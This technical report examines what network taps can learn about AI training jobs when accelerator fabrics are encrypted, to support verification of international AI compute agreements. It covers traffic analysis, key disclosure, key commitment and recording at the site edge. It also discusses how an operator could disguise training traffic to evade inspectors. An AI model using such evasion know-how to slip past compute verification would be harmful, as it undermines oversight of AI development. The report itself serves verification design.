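The inspector can also estimate the size of the model. A card in a ring of eight sends 14/8 of the gradient payload, so 3.5 GB sent means 2 GB of gradients. *The Life of a Token* estimates the gradient payload as the number of parameters times the bytes per gradient. A 2 GB payload therefore suggests a model of 1 billion parameters with 16-bit gradients, or 500 million with 32-bit gradients. The header fields don't show which format the software uses.

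**MACsec on the cable** hides the ring and the number of connections from an inspector, but leaves the average message size and the step rhythm readable. The bursts on the eight cables show that the servers probably work together, but not readily who sends to whom, because every burst looks alike. *Ofan* (2026), a study of load balancing for training, notes that in most collectives every participant sends the same amount, uses the same packet size and starts at roughly the same time.

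At a mirror port on a MACsec-protected switch, the inspector recovers everything that was readable without encryption.

**IPsec transport mode** leaves the IP addresses readable, so an inspector can still identify the ring. If all four queue pairs share one security association, the inspector can't count them, but can still calculate the average message size from the frame lengths. The sequence numbers give a count of packets that are almost all gradients, because A's acknowledgements go to H under a different association from the one that carries gradients from A to B.

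**IPsec tunnel mode.** A tunnel between each pair of network cards reveals the same things as transport mode if the outer addresses belong to those cards. A tunnel between two sites hides much more. If A through D are at one site and E through H at the other, the gradients cross the line only from D to E and from H to A. The inspector sees 3.5 GB in each direction every second but doesn't learn how many accelerators are involved.

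Even then, the volume limits how large the gradients can be. In a ring all-reduce between two accelerators, each sends exactly the size of its gradients, and in a very large ring each sends almost twice that. If the inspector assumes a single ring all-reduce per step, the 3.5 GB corresponds to between 1.75 and 3.5 GB of gradients.

**PSP.** At every offset, an inspector can work out the ring from the IP addresses and the rhythm from the timestamps, even with sampled packets. If each queue pair has its own key, the inspector can also count four SPIs per neighbour. At offset 0, the frame lengths still reveal the average message size, and offset 1 adds only the inner ports. At offset 5, the inspector can work out the length of each message to within one packet, even though the message length field is still hidden, because the operation codes mark the first and last packets and the sequence numbers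 show how many lie between them.

**TSS** leaves the ring and the rhythm readable but hides the number of connections. It also hides the message size in this example, because all 256 packets of a message have the same length. If the operator gives each job its own secure domain, the domain identifier confirms that the eight servers are working on the same job. The packet counter gives each card's packet total, including acknowledgements.

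Real jobs are more complicated, partly because NVIDIA's library NCCL can use trees instead of rings and can divide one collective among several channels, each with its own ring or tree. To reproduce real traffic in a simulator, *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026) needed the algorithm, number of channels, data size and slice configuration of each collective. It took these from profiler traces and NCCL's logs on the servers. An inspector on the cable has neither the traces nor the logs. Jobs that also split the model's parameters among accelerators exchange those parameters as well as gradients, so calculating back from 3.5 GB to 2 GB would give the wrong answer.

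### Studies that reconstruct training jobs from traffic

Cloud providers have a problem similar to an inspector's. They own the network but usually can't look inside their customers' training jobs, so some infer what they need from the traffic.

LLMPrism, a diagnosis system from 2025, uses network flow data to recognise individual training jobs, then identify how each job divides its work, and then reconstruct the timeline of its steps. Flow data normally records which addresses communicated, when, and how much. End-to-end encryption between network cards would leave all of this readable. MACsec would hide the addresses from a tap, but not from the switches that usually export flow records. A tunnel between sites would merge the flows.

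A system at Alibaba Cloud needs even less. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *SkeletonHunter*, describe how the company works out which network cards in a job exchange data, so that it can test only the paths in use. In one example with 512 GPUs, a GPU's card had 64 possible partners on its part of the network but communicated with only nine. The system infers the pattern as follows:

1. It measures the throughput of each network card once a second.
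2. It converts each series of measurements into frequencies, which describe the card's rhythm of bursts and pauses.
3. It groups cards with similar rhythms. Cards in one group probably do the same work on different copies of the model, so the size of a group gives the number of copies.
4. It compares the timing of the bursts to put the pipeline stages in order, since cards that handle earlier layers show the same burst sooner.

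This method uses no packet headers, so per-packet encryption wouldn't defeat it. A tap on a server's cable can measure throughput under MACsec, IPsec, PSP or TSS. But the provider already knows which cards belong to each job and how many GPUs the customer requested. An inspector would have to find that out first, and MACsec makes it harder.

Alibaba ran the system in a cloud with over 40,000 GPUs, and the evaluation covers more than 2 million training tasks over six months. The reported precision of 98.2% and recall of 99.3% are for detecting network failures. Liu and colleagues don't separately report how often the system inferred the groups correctly. They also warn that the inference may fail for debugging jobs and for new ways of dividing up a model.

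Training traffic is easy to analyse because it repeats. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) examined a real trace from an 18-billion-parameter model on 256 GPUs and found 65,870 sets of flows that shared links at the same time, but only 1,488 distinct patterns among them. An inspector who misses part of a run may therefore see the same pattern again soon after.

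*FlowPulse* (Krebs, Gavrilenko and colleagues, 2025) uses this repetition to find faulty links. If a sender sprays its packets over all working paths, each path should carry the same share in every step. With sixteen spine switches, each path would carry about 219 MB of the 3.5 GB sent from A to B, or 233 MB if one switch had failed. In simulations with 32 leaf switches, the method detected faults that affected as little as 1% of a link's traffic, so the volumes must have been very steady.

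An inspector could use the same steadiness to estimate a job's total traffic from one tap inside the fabric, if they knew the number of paths and could separate the job's traffic from the rest. FlowPulse separates it using a tag with the iteration number, which the communication library adds to each packet. Hop-by-hop MACsec would leave the tag readable to the switches. End-to-end encryption would prevent this way of separating the traffic if it covered the tag.

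Without a tag or addresses, several jobs on one link are hard to separate. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a Japanese training cluster, found that the byte counters on the cluster's switches couldn't be attributed to individual jobs. During one job's peak, another job on six servers inflated the totals. The cluster recorded measurements every 60 seconds, which smoothed out bursts shorter than a second. To see the steps in the eight-server example, an inspector would need many measurements per second.

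An inspector may be able to distinguish training from inference just by counting bytes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured traffic every 15 seconds between two servers with two A100 GPUs each. Training runs averaged 2 to 3 GB per second, while text inference averaged about 10 kB per second. Image generation was the busiest inference task, peaking at about 700 kB per second. All four encryption methods would leave a difference this large visible.

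But the experiment made the difference nearly as large as possible, because the text model ran entirely on one server and hardly needed the link. Large inference systems spread one model over many servers and may move key-value caches between them, which would produce much more traffic inside the cluster. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their four GPUs and small models may not be representative. They also chose their limit of 1 MB per second after seeing the results, so the experiment doesn't provide an error rate for new workloads.

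None of these studies tested RDMA traffic under encryption, and no study from 2026 appears to have done so. The conclusions about which encryption would defeat each method are inferred from the fields that method uses, and nobody seems to have checked them on a real fabric.

### Evidence from other encrypted traffic

Researchers have tested more directly what encrypted traffic reveals on other networks. *FLARE* (2025) recorded encrypted Wi-Fi traffic from federated learning, in which separate devices train on their own data and send model updates to a server. It used the size, direction and timing of packets in windows of about five minutes to distinguish convolutional from recurrent neural networks, two broad families of model.

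Telling model families apart is harder. *FLINT* (2026), a study of federated learning over 5G, found that coarse communication statistics were not enough to distinguish modern ones. An inspector of a training fabric would probably face a similar limit. The volume of gradients may suggest how many parameters a model has, but two models with the same number of parameters could produce nearly the same traffic.

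Other researchers study the traffic between users and a language model. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) describes earlier attacks that identified models or prompt topics from encrypted traffic, and sets up a common benchmark for them. The attacks rely on packet sizes and timing that follow the text as the model generates it. A gradient transfer consists almost entirely of full-size packets, so those results provide little evidence about what a tap inside a training cluster could recover.

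### When the operator shapes the traffic

All these results come from systems whose operators weren't trying to hide communication patterns. An operator who expects an inspection could easily remove some of the clues in the eight-server example. Varying the message sizes would make the average less informative, and using one association for many queue pairs would hide how many there are. Neither would change the 3.5 GB that each card sends in every step. The operator would need padding or a constant sending rate to hide the step rhythm as well.

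The operator could also have the servers communicate less. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this with DiLoCo, a training method in which each server trains alone for many steps before exchanging updates. Exchanging updates once every 500 steps cut the traffic between the servers from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The exchanges still produced spikes of 150 to 200 MB per second, far above the inference traffic, and these triggered the alert.

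A more careful operator would spread each exchange over the whole interval to remove the spikes. If the run took as long as the ordinary one, its average rate would still be about 20 MB per second, or 20 times the limit. This estimate applies only to this model and this interval. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe their test as a naive attempt at evasion, and call their software "trivially spoofable" because it runs on the operator's machines. A separate tap would remove that weakness, but the operator could still change the traffic.

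*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tested more kinds of disguise, trying four strategies for hiding training on servers with eight GPUs, including spreading communication out over time. Its classifier, trained to recognise the collectives used in training models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, could still detect disguised training when the operator altered the communication pattern. However, it used readings from the GPUs and their NVLink connections inside the servers, so the result doesn't show that a tap on an Ethernet cable would work as well.

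*Defending against Traffic Analysis Attacks with Flexible In-Network Obfuscation*, by Xie, Li and colleagues, describes existing general-purpose defences against traffic analysis as weak, bandwidth-heavy or hard to deploy because they need coordination. Coordination should be easier for the operator of an AI cluster, who controls both ends of every connection. Bandwidth is the more serious obstacle, since training already fills the links during its bursts.

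An inspector with power measurements could look for the rhythm of training in them, even if it is hidden on the network. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a training run as alternating between high power during calculation and low power while the accelerators exchange gradients. The average rhythm depends on the model, the batch size and the hardware, and stays roughly constant within a run.

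Padding and dummy packets can only add to the traffic. So if taps cover every cable between two groups of accelerators, the byte count is an upper limit on the data the groups exchanged over those cables, whatever the encryption. This doesn't give the inspector an equally firm limit on model size, because the operator could compress the gradients or exchange them less often.

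## Can a network tap still support verification when the fabric is encrypted?

A tap on an encrypted fabric can still support verification if the operator later discloses the keys, or if the inspector can tap a place where the traffic is unencrypted. Otherwise the inspector has only packet sizes, timing and the headers that the operator's settings leave readable. These may contradict what the operator declares about its cluster, but the inspector can't use them to confirm what the cluster computed.

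### How tap-based verification would work

Suppose an agreement requires AI developers to report every large training run. The operator of a cluster would declare how it used its accelerators, including the models, data and code, and inspectors would check that the declarations are accurate and complete. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note last updated in April 2026, proposes the following procedure:

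1. Taps under the inspector's control copy the traffic entering and leaving groups of accelerators.
2. The tap records the time, the headers and a hash of the contents, and signs the record so that nobody can change it unnoticed.
3. The operator keeps the contents, or enough information to recreate them.
4. Later, the inspector selects some of the records. The operator supplies the contents, and the inspector checks that they match the hashes and fit the declarations.

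The hash is cryptographic, typically 32 bytes long, and much stronger than the hashes that switches use to choose paths. Nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash, so the operator can't swap the contents afterwards, and the inspector doesn't have to receive any model weights in the meantime.

Cankaya's 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, develops the fourth step. The operator writes a manifest listing the file, prompt or answer behind each stretch of hashes. The contents go into a sealed facility on the operator's site, where at least three separate computers check them. The operator, the inspector and a third party each trust a different one. Each computer re-runs the declared computation, and the facility releases a verdict only if they agree.

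Checking a random sample is enough to deter large violations. If a fraction p of the declarations is false and the inspector checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false declaration is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 3,000 checks, the inspector has a 95% chance of catching an operator who falsifies one declaration in a thousand, however large the cluster is. But this assumes that every check of a false declaration exposes it, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that for traffic between accelerators.

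*Verifying International Agreements on AI* outlines a similar protocol, in which taps log random samples of everything that enters or leaves the accelerators, including the small programs (kernels) that run on them. Inspectors would then have to use the logs to verify that the cluster ran only the declared code, which the paper calls "an unsolved problem". It suggests either predicting from the declared code what the traffic should contain, or working backwards from the traffic to the code. Inspectors would face this problem even if the fabric were unencrypted.

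Traffic volume is another difficulty. In the research note's example, the links from a 256-GPU unit to other units have a total capacity of about 205 terabits per second. Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every link and using an optical switch to send traffic from one randomly chosen link at a time to a recorder. Recording 0.01% of the capacity would mean processing about 20 gigabits per second.

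The operator can't store all this traffic either. In the ring all-reduce among eight servers, each server sends 3.5 GB every second, or about 300 terabytes a day. The research note therefore suggests that the taps could keep the sampled data itself instead of hashes. It also proposes that the operator label each transfer with the job, layer and training step, so inspectors can find the matching computation. Encryption between network cards would hide these labels along with the data.

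### Disclosing the keys later

Encryption need not prevent verification from a network tap, because the operator usually has the keys. Cankaya argues that an operator can save each session key and disclose it after the session ends. Cankaya and colleagues use this approach in a design where the operator stores the keys next to its own unencrypted records, and a verification facility uses them to decrypt the captured traffic. Waiting until the session ends protects the operator, because anyone with a key still in use could read current traffic and forge packets with a valid ICV.

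*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more cautious, concluding that taps are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the operator shares the key. It warns that sharing the key may weaken security and, to address this, suggests confining disclosed keys to chips that the operator oversees.

Some organisations already save keys so that they can decrypt recorded traffic later. *Build Implementation*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes systems that register TLS session keys with a key-management platform for this purpose. These organisations are examining traffic on their own networks, so they have no reason to register false keys, but an inspector can't assume that an operator would register the real ones.

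Keys take up little space. On a full 400-gigabit link, MACsec with 32-bit packet numbers needs about 320 keys a day in each direction if the two ends change keys after using 75% of the numbers. At 32 bytes each, that is about 10 kB of keys for 4.3 petabytes of traffic.

To decrypt a packet, the facility also needs the number that AES-GCM must never repeat under one key. The methods differ in how much of it a tap can record:

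- **PSP:** all of it, since it consists of the SPI and the initialization vector.
- **ESP:** the 8-byte initialization vector, but not the fixed 4-byte value that the two ends share.
- **MACsec:** the packet number, though often not the channel identifier. With extended packet numbering, the operator would also have to supply the upper half of the number and a further value from the key agreement.

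AES-GCM always produces the same output from the same inputs, so the operator doesn't have to store the ciphertext. The operator can instead encrypt the original packet again and show that the result matches the recorded hash. This works only if every input is identical to the one used the first time. PSP's initialization vector is a timestamp, which nobody could reconstruct from the data, so the tap or the operator has to record it. On a full 400-gigabit link, recording it takes about 95 MB per second, or 0.2% of the traffic.

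The methods also differ in how much traffic a single key decrypts. A PSP key decrypts one connection. An IPsec key typically decrypts all traffic in one direction between two network cards, and a MACsec key decrypts everything that crossed a cable in one direction while the key was in use. With TSS, the domain key decrypts the traffic of every card in the domain. PSP therefore best suits an operator who wants to disclose only a few samples.

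### Are most accelerator interconnects unencrypted?

Cankaya also argues that inspectors will rarely encounter encryption for now. According to the research note, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia, and accelerators from AMD, Cerebras and Groq don't encrypt the links between chips, and most frontier AI computing runs on unencrypted internal fabrics. Cankaya treats NVIDIA, which is adding encryption to its platform, as an exception.

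Google's own statements seem to contradict this. Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh wrote in 2022 that Google uses PSP for traffic inside its data centres as well as between them. Google Cloud's *Encryption in transit*, last updated in April 2025, confirms that it still does. But TPUs inside one of Google's AI supercomputers communicate over a dedicated interconnect called ICI, and GPUs communicate over NVLink. The document treats both as separate from the networks it describes, and doesn't state whether Google encrypts them.

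Both accounts can therefore be right. Traffic between TPUs in one pod, a tightly connected group of machines, travels over ICI and may well be unencrypted. If a training job uses several pods that exchange gradients over the data centre network, PSP probably protects that traffic. The research note's claim about links between chips is consistent with this, but its broader claim about internal fabrics doesn't hold for Google if "fabric" includes the data centre network.

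The links most likely to be unencrypted are also among the hardest to tap. Cankaya points out that Google's optical links inside a pod carry both directions on one fibre and have little light to spare for a splitter. A pod can contain over 9,000 TPUs, enough for a large training run, so a tap outside the pod might capture few of the gradients. NVIDIA's NVLink connections within a rack run over copper, where a passive splitter doesn't work.

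The claim is more plausible for RDMA fabrics at other companies, because neither native InfiniBand nor MRC appears to have built-in encryption, and NVIDIA's MACsec offload was still at alpha level in September 2025. But an operator could have added encryption without saying so publicly, and nobody appears to have surveyed what operators do.

Encryption practice can also change within a few years. In the system that Google (2017) described, traffic between services always had integrity protection, but encryption was optional within sites Google controlled. By 2022 Google was encrypting almost all data in transit. An agreement meant to last a decade would have to work on encrypted fabrics even if most are unencrypted when it begins.

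### Keys that the operator can't reach

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that hides data and keys even from the server's owner, so cloud customers don't have to trust the provider. If a TEE generates a session key and deletes it afterwards, neither the operator nor the manufacturer can recover it, so it can't be disclosed later. Cankaya suggests that an active device in the middle of the connection could decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic, but expects this to be more complex and somewhat slower.

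Encrypted fabrics are still uncommon. On NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, TEEs pass data through encrypted buffers, which slows transfers. According to the research note, encrypted RDMA with little loss of speed will probably need the Rubin generation or later. Encryption will therefore obstruct network taps more often as operators replace their hardware.

An operator may still be able to save encryption keys when hardware does the encrypting. With PSP, the sender's software handles each connection's key and can save it. With IPsec offload, software on the server or the card normally sets up each security association and its key. MACsec keys may be harder to get, because switches often agree on them among themselves and the operator might need new switch software to save them. An inspector therefore needs to know where each key originates and whether the operator can export it.

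### How far an inspector can trust readable headers

The operator's own equipment writes nearly every readable field, so an IP address, traffic class or packet counter is a claim by the party under inspection. The inspector can't check the integrity check value (ICV) while the key is secret. Even after the operator discloses the key, a valid ICV rules out only tampering by outsiders, and the inspector is mainly worried about the operator. In transport mode, neither ESP nor PSP authenticates the IP addresses, so a valid ICV doesn't show that outsiders left them unchanged.

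Readable headers still have some value because they have to agree with the declarations, with each other and with what taps record elsewhere. Fields that the network acts on deserve more trust than labels that nothing depends on. For example, a packet normally needs a working destination address to arrive, although the operator also configures the switches, which weakens this assurance.

### AES-GCM and the choice of key

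With later disclosure, the inspector sees a ciphertext first and receives a key afterwards, and needs to be sure that the two servers used that key. AES-GCM doesn't guarantee this, because its ICV is designed to detect changes by people who don't have the key, not to tie a ciphertext to a single key. Someone who controls the keys may be able to create a ciphertext that passes the ICV check under more than one key and decrypts to different contents under each.

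If the tap hashed encrypted traffic, the hash in its record doesn't solve this, because it establishes which ciphertext was sent but not which key encrypted it. MACsec, IPsec, PSP and TSS can all use AES-GCM, so they all share this problem. It hardly matters for ordinary network security, where the sender and receiver are on the same side. It matters in verification because one party holds every key and the other has to rely on the keys that party discloses.

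### Which settings each remedy needs

There are several ways to strengthen the evidence, and each depends on how the operator configures the encryption.

| Remedy | MACsec | IPsec | PSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check addresses against cables | Offset of 30 with IPv4 or 50 with IPv6 | Transport mode, or a tunnel between the two network cards | Transport mode, any crypt offset |
| Commit to keys in advance | Any setting | Either mode | Any crypt offset |
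| Leave tapped links unencrypted | Authentication only | Integrity-only ESP | PSP turned off, since the offset reaches at most 252 bytes |
| Record at the site's edge | Encryption that ends before the tap | A tunnel between sites that ends before the tap | Disclosed keys, if PSP runs from server to server across the edge |

### Checking addresses against cables

An inspector who has traced a cable from server A to its leaf switch knows that any traffic reaching the switch on that cable came from A, whatever the headers contain. Cankaya considers a wire's location better assurance than a packet's addresses, and notes that several taps along a path help detect unexpected routing. If the operator also keeps its compute, storage and management networks on separate cables, a cable's location shows what kind of traffic it should carry.

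A cable's location is useful to an inspector under any encryption, including MACsec with no offset. The settings in the table matter only if the inspector also wants to compare that location with the IP addresses in the traffic. That comparison would be difficult with MACsec on a fast fabric, because extended packet numbering appears to rule out the offset that would leave the addresses readable.

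A cable's position identifies a server most precisely when the cable connects directly to it, but Cankaya expects the links between leaf and spine switches to be the lowest practical place to tap in most clusters. Below that level there are more cables, and many are copper or have too little spare light for a splitter. A cable between a leaf and a spine carries traffic from every server under that leaf, so its position identifies only the group.

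Someone also has to make sure that no one moves the cables. Cankaya's working paper calls for continuous monitoring of the taps' cabling, the site's perimeter and the people who enter the site, along with random inspections of the optical parts.

### Committing to keys in advance

An operator can close the gap left by AES-GCM by committing to each key before using it:

1. When two devices agree on a new key, the operator sends the inspector a hash of the key, together with the readable identifier that packets under this key will have.
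2. The devices start to use the key, and the tap records their traffic.
3. After the key expires, the operator discloses it inside the verification facility.
4. The facility hashes the disclosed key, compares the result with the earlier hash and then decrypts the recorded packets.

The hash doesn't reveal a random 128-bit key, and the operator can't feasibly find a second key with the same hash. The commitment must arrive before the traffic, because a later one proves much less.

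For IPsec and PSP, the readable identifier is the SPI together with the receiver's address. For MACsec, it is the association number, the cable and the direction. MACsec reuses its four association numbers, so the commitment also needs a start time. The operator should also commit to any other secret input to decryption, such as ESP's fixed 4-byte value.

PSP needs the most commitments because every connection has its own key. Google designed for a peak of 100,000 new connections per second, at which the hashes alone would total 3.2 MB per second. A training fabric with long-lived connections would need far fewer commitments, and an operator could combine many keys under one hash.

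Cankaya and colleagues see a risk in letting the operator choose its keys freely, and suggest that the operator and inspector generate them jointly. In their procedure for random numbers, each side commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them. For encryption keys, the operator would have to keep its number secret until the key expired, or the inspector's device could decrypt live traffic. PSP doesn't currently allow joint key generation, because the receiving card calculates each key from a device key that neither side can choose.

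A key commitment ensures that a packet can decrypt to only one plaintext. The inspector still has to determine whether that plaintext came from the declared computation, which requires analyzing the logs, a problem that remains unsolved.

### Leaving tapped links unencrypted

The operator could instead agree not to encrypt the traffic that inspectors sample. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions normally running clusters without confidential computing. If another part of the verification system depends on confidential computing, the operator could turn it on for occasional tests on a small share of the hardware.

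Unencrypted traffic is easiest to limit with MACsec, which encrypts each cable separately. The operator can switch the tapped cables to authentication only and keep encrypting the rest. Integrity-only ESP would leave packets readable along their whole path, including inside the switches. In 2017, Google similarly required integrity protection for its internal traffic but made encryption optional inside its own sites.

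The obvious drawback is that a thief with a tap could read the same gradients as the inspector. Cankaya argues that customers lose less privacy than it may seem, because most privacy-focused AI services already rely on measures such as not keeping logs. They do lose the protection a TEE gives against a malicious operator. This argument is about customers' data, so it may be less convincing to an operator worried about its model weights.

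The tap must not leak data either. In Cankaya's working paper, the tap sends out only hashes, over a fibre with a splitter that gives the operator a copy. The operator calculates the same hashes from its own records to confirm that nothing else left the building.

### Recording at the site's edge

Cankaya and colleagues avoid most of the fabric's encryption by recording only what enters and leaves the site. Their gateway is behind the point where the site removes TLS, so it can normally hash unencrypted contents. It also overwrites header fields that the operator could otherwise set freely, such as source ports, with random numbers that both sides generate together.

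There is also far less traffic to record at the edge. Cankaya estimates that a 256-GPU unit answering user requests at full capacity sends about 0.77 gigabits per second to the outside world, so the operator can keep all of it. The unit's links to other units in the earlier example have more than 250,000 times that capacity. Recording at the edge would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre, compared with 0.2% to 1.5% for taps on the compute fabric.

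The two proposals disagree about whether traffic at the data centre boundary would be encrypted. The research note predicts that it will often be unencrypted, because providers usually remove TLS before the traffic reaches the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues expect ciphertext there, so they put their gateway further inside. Google's practice is closer to the second description. According to Google Cloud, its front-end servers remove the user's TLS and then encrypt the traffic again on its way to other services, using PSP where the network cards support it. A gateway just behind those servers would record ciphertext, so the inspector would still need disclosed keys and commitments.

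Encryption between sites is simpler to deal with if it ends in a separate device. Inspectors can then read the traffic by tapping the inner side of an IPsec gateway, or of a MACsec device on a long-distance line, provided no other encryption remains.

A tap at the edge makes it hard to remove the results of undeclared computation from the site unnoticed, but it doesn't directly detect the computation. It works only if every connection to the outside passes through it, and the inspector also has to account for the outputs by re-running the model. Cankaya and colleagues consider imperfect reproduction of outputs the largest remaining gap. In the later working paper, Cankaya is more optimistic and argues that exact reproduction is possible if the operator avoids calculations whose order varies and records details such as the hardware, software versions and batch sizes.

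Training needs a wider boundary than answering user requests does. The working paper suggests drawing it around the whole training cluster, or adding taps on the compute and storage fabrics. If the boundary surrounds the whole cluster, the gradients never cross a tap, so encrypting them doesn't affect the record. The inspector then has to check the training run from the data and code that went in, the model that came out, and whatever the operator saved during the run.
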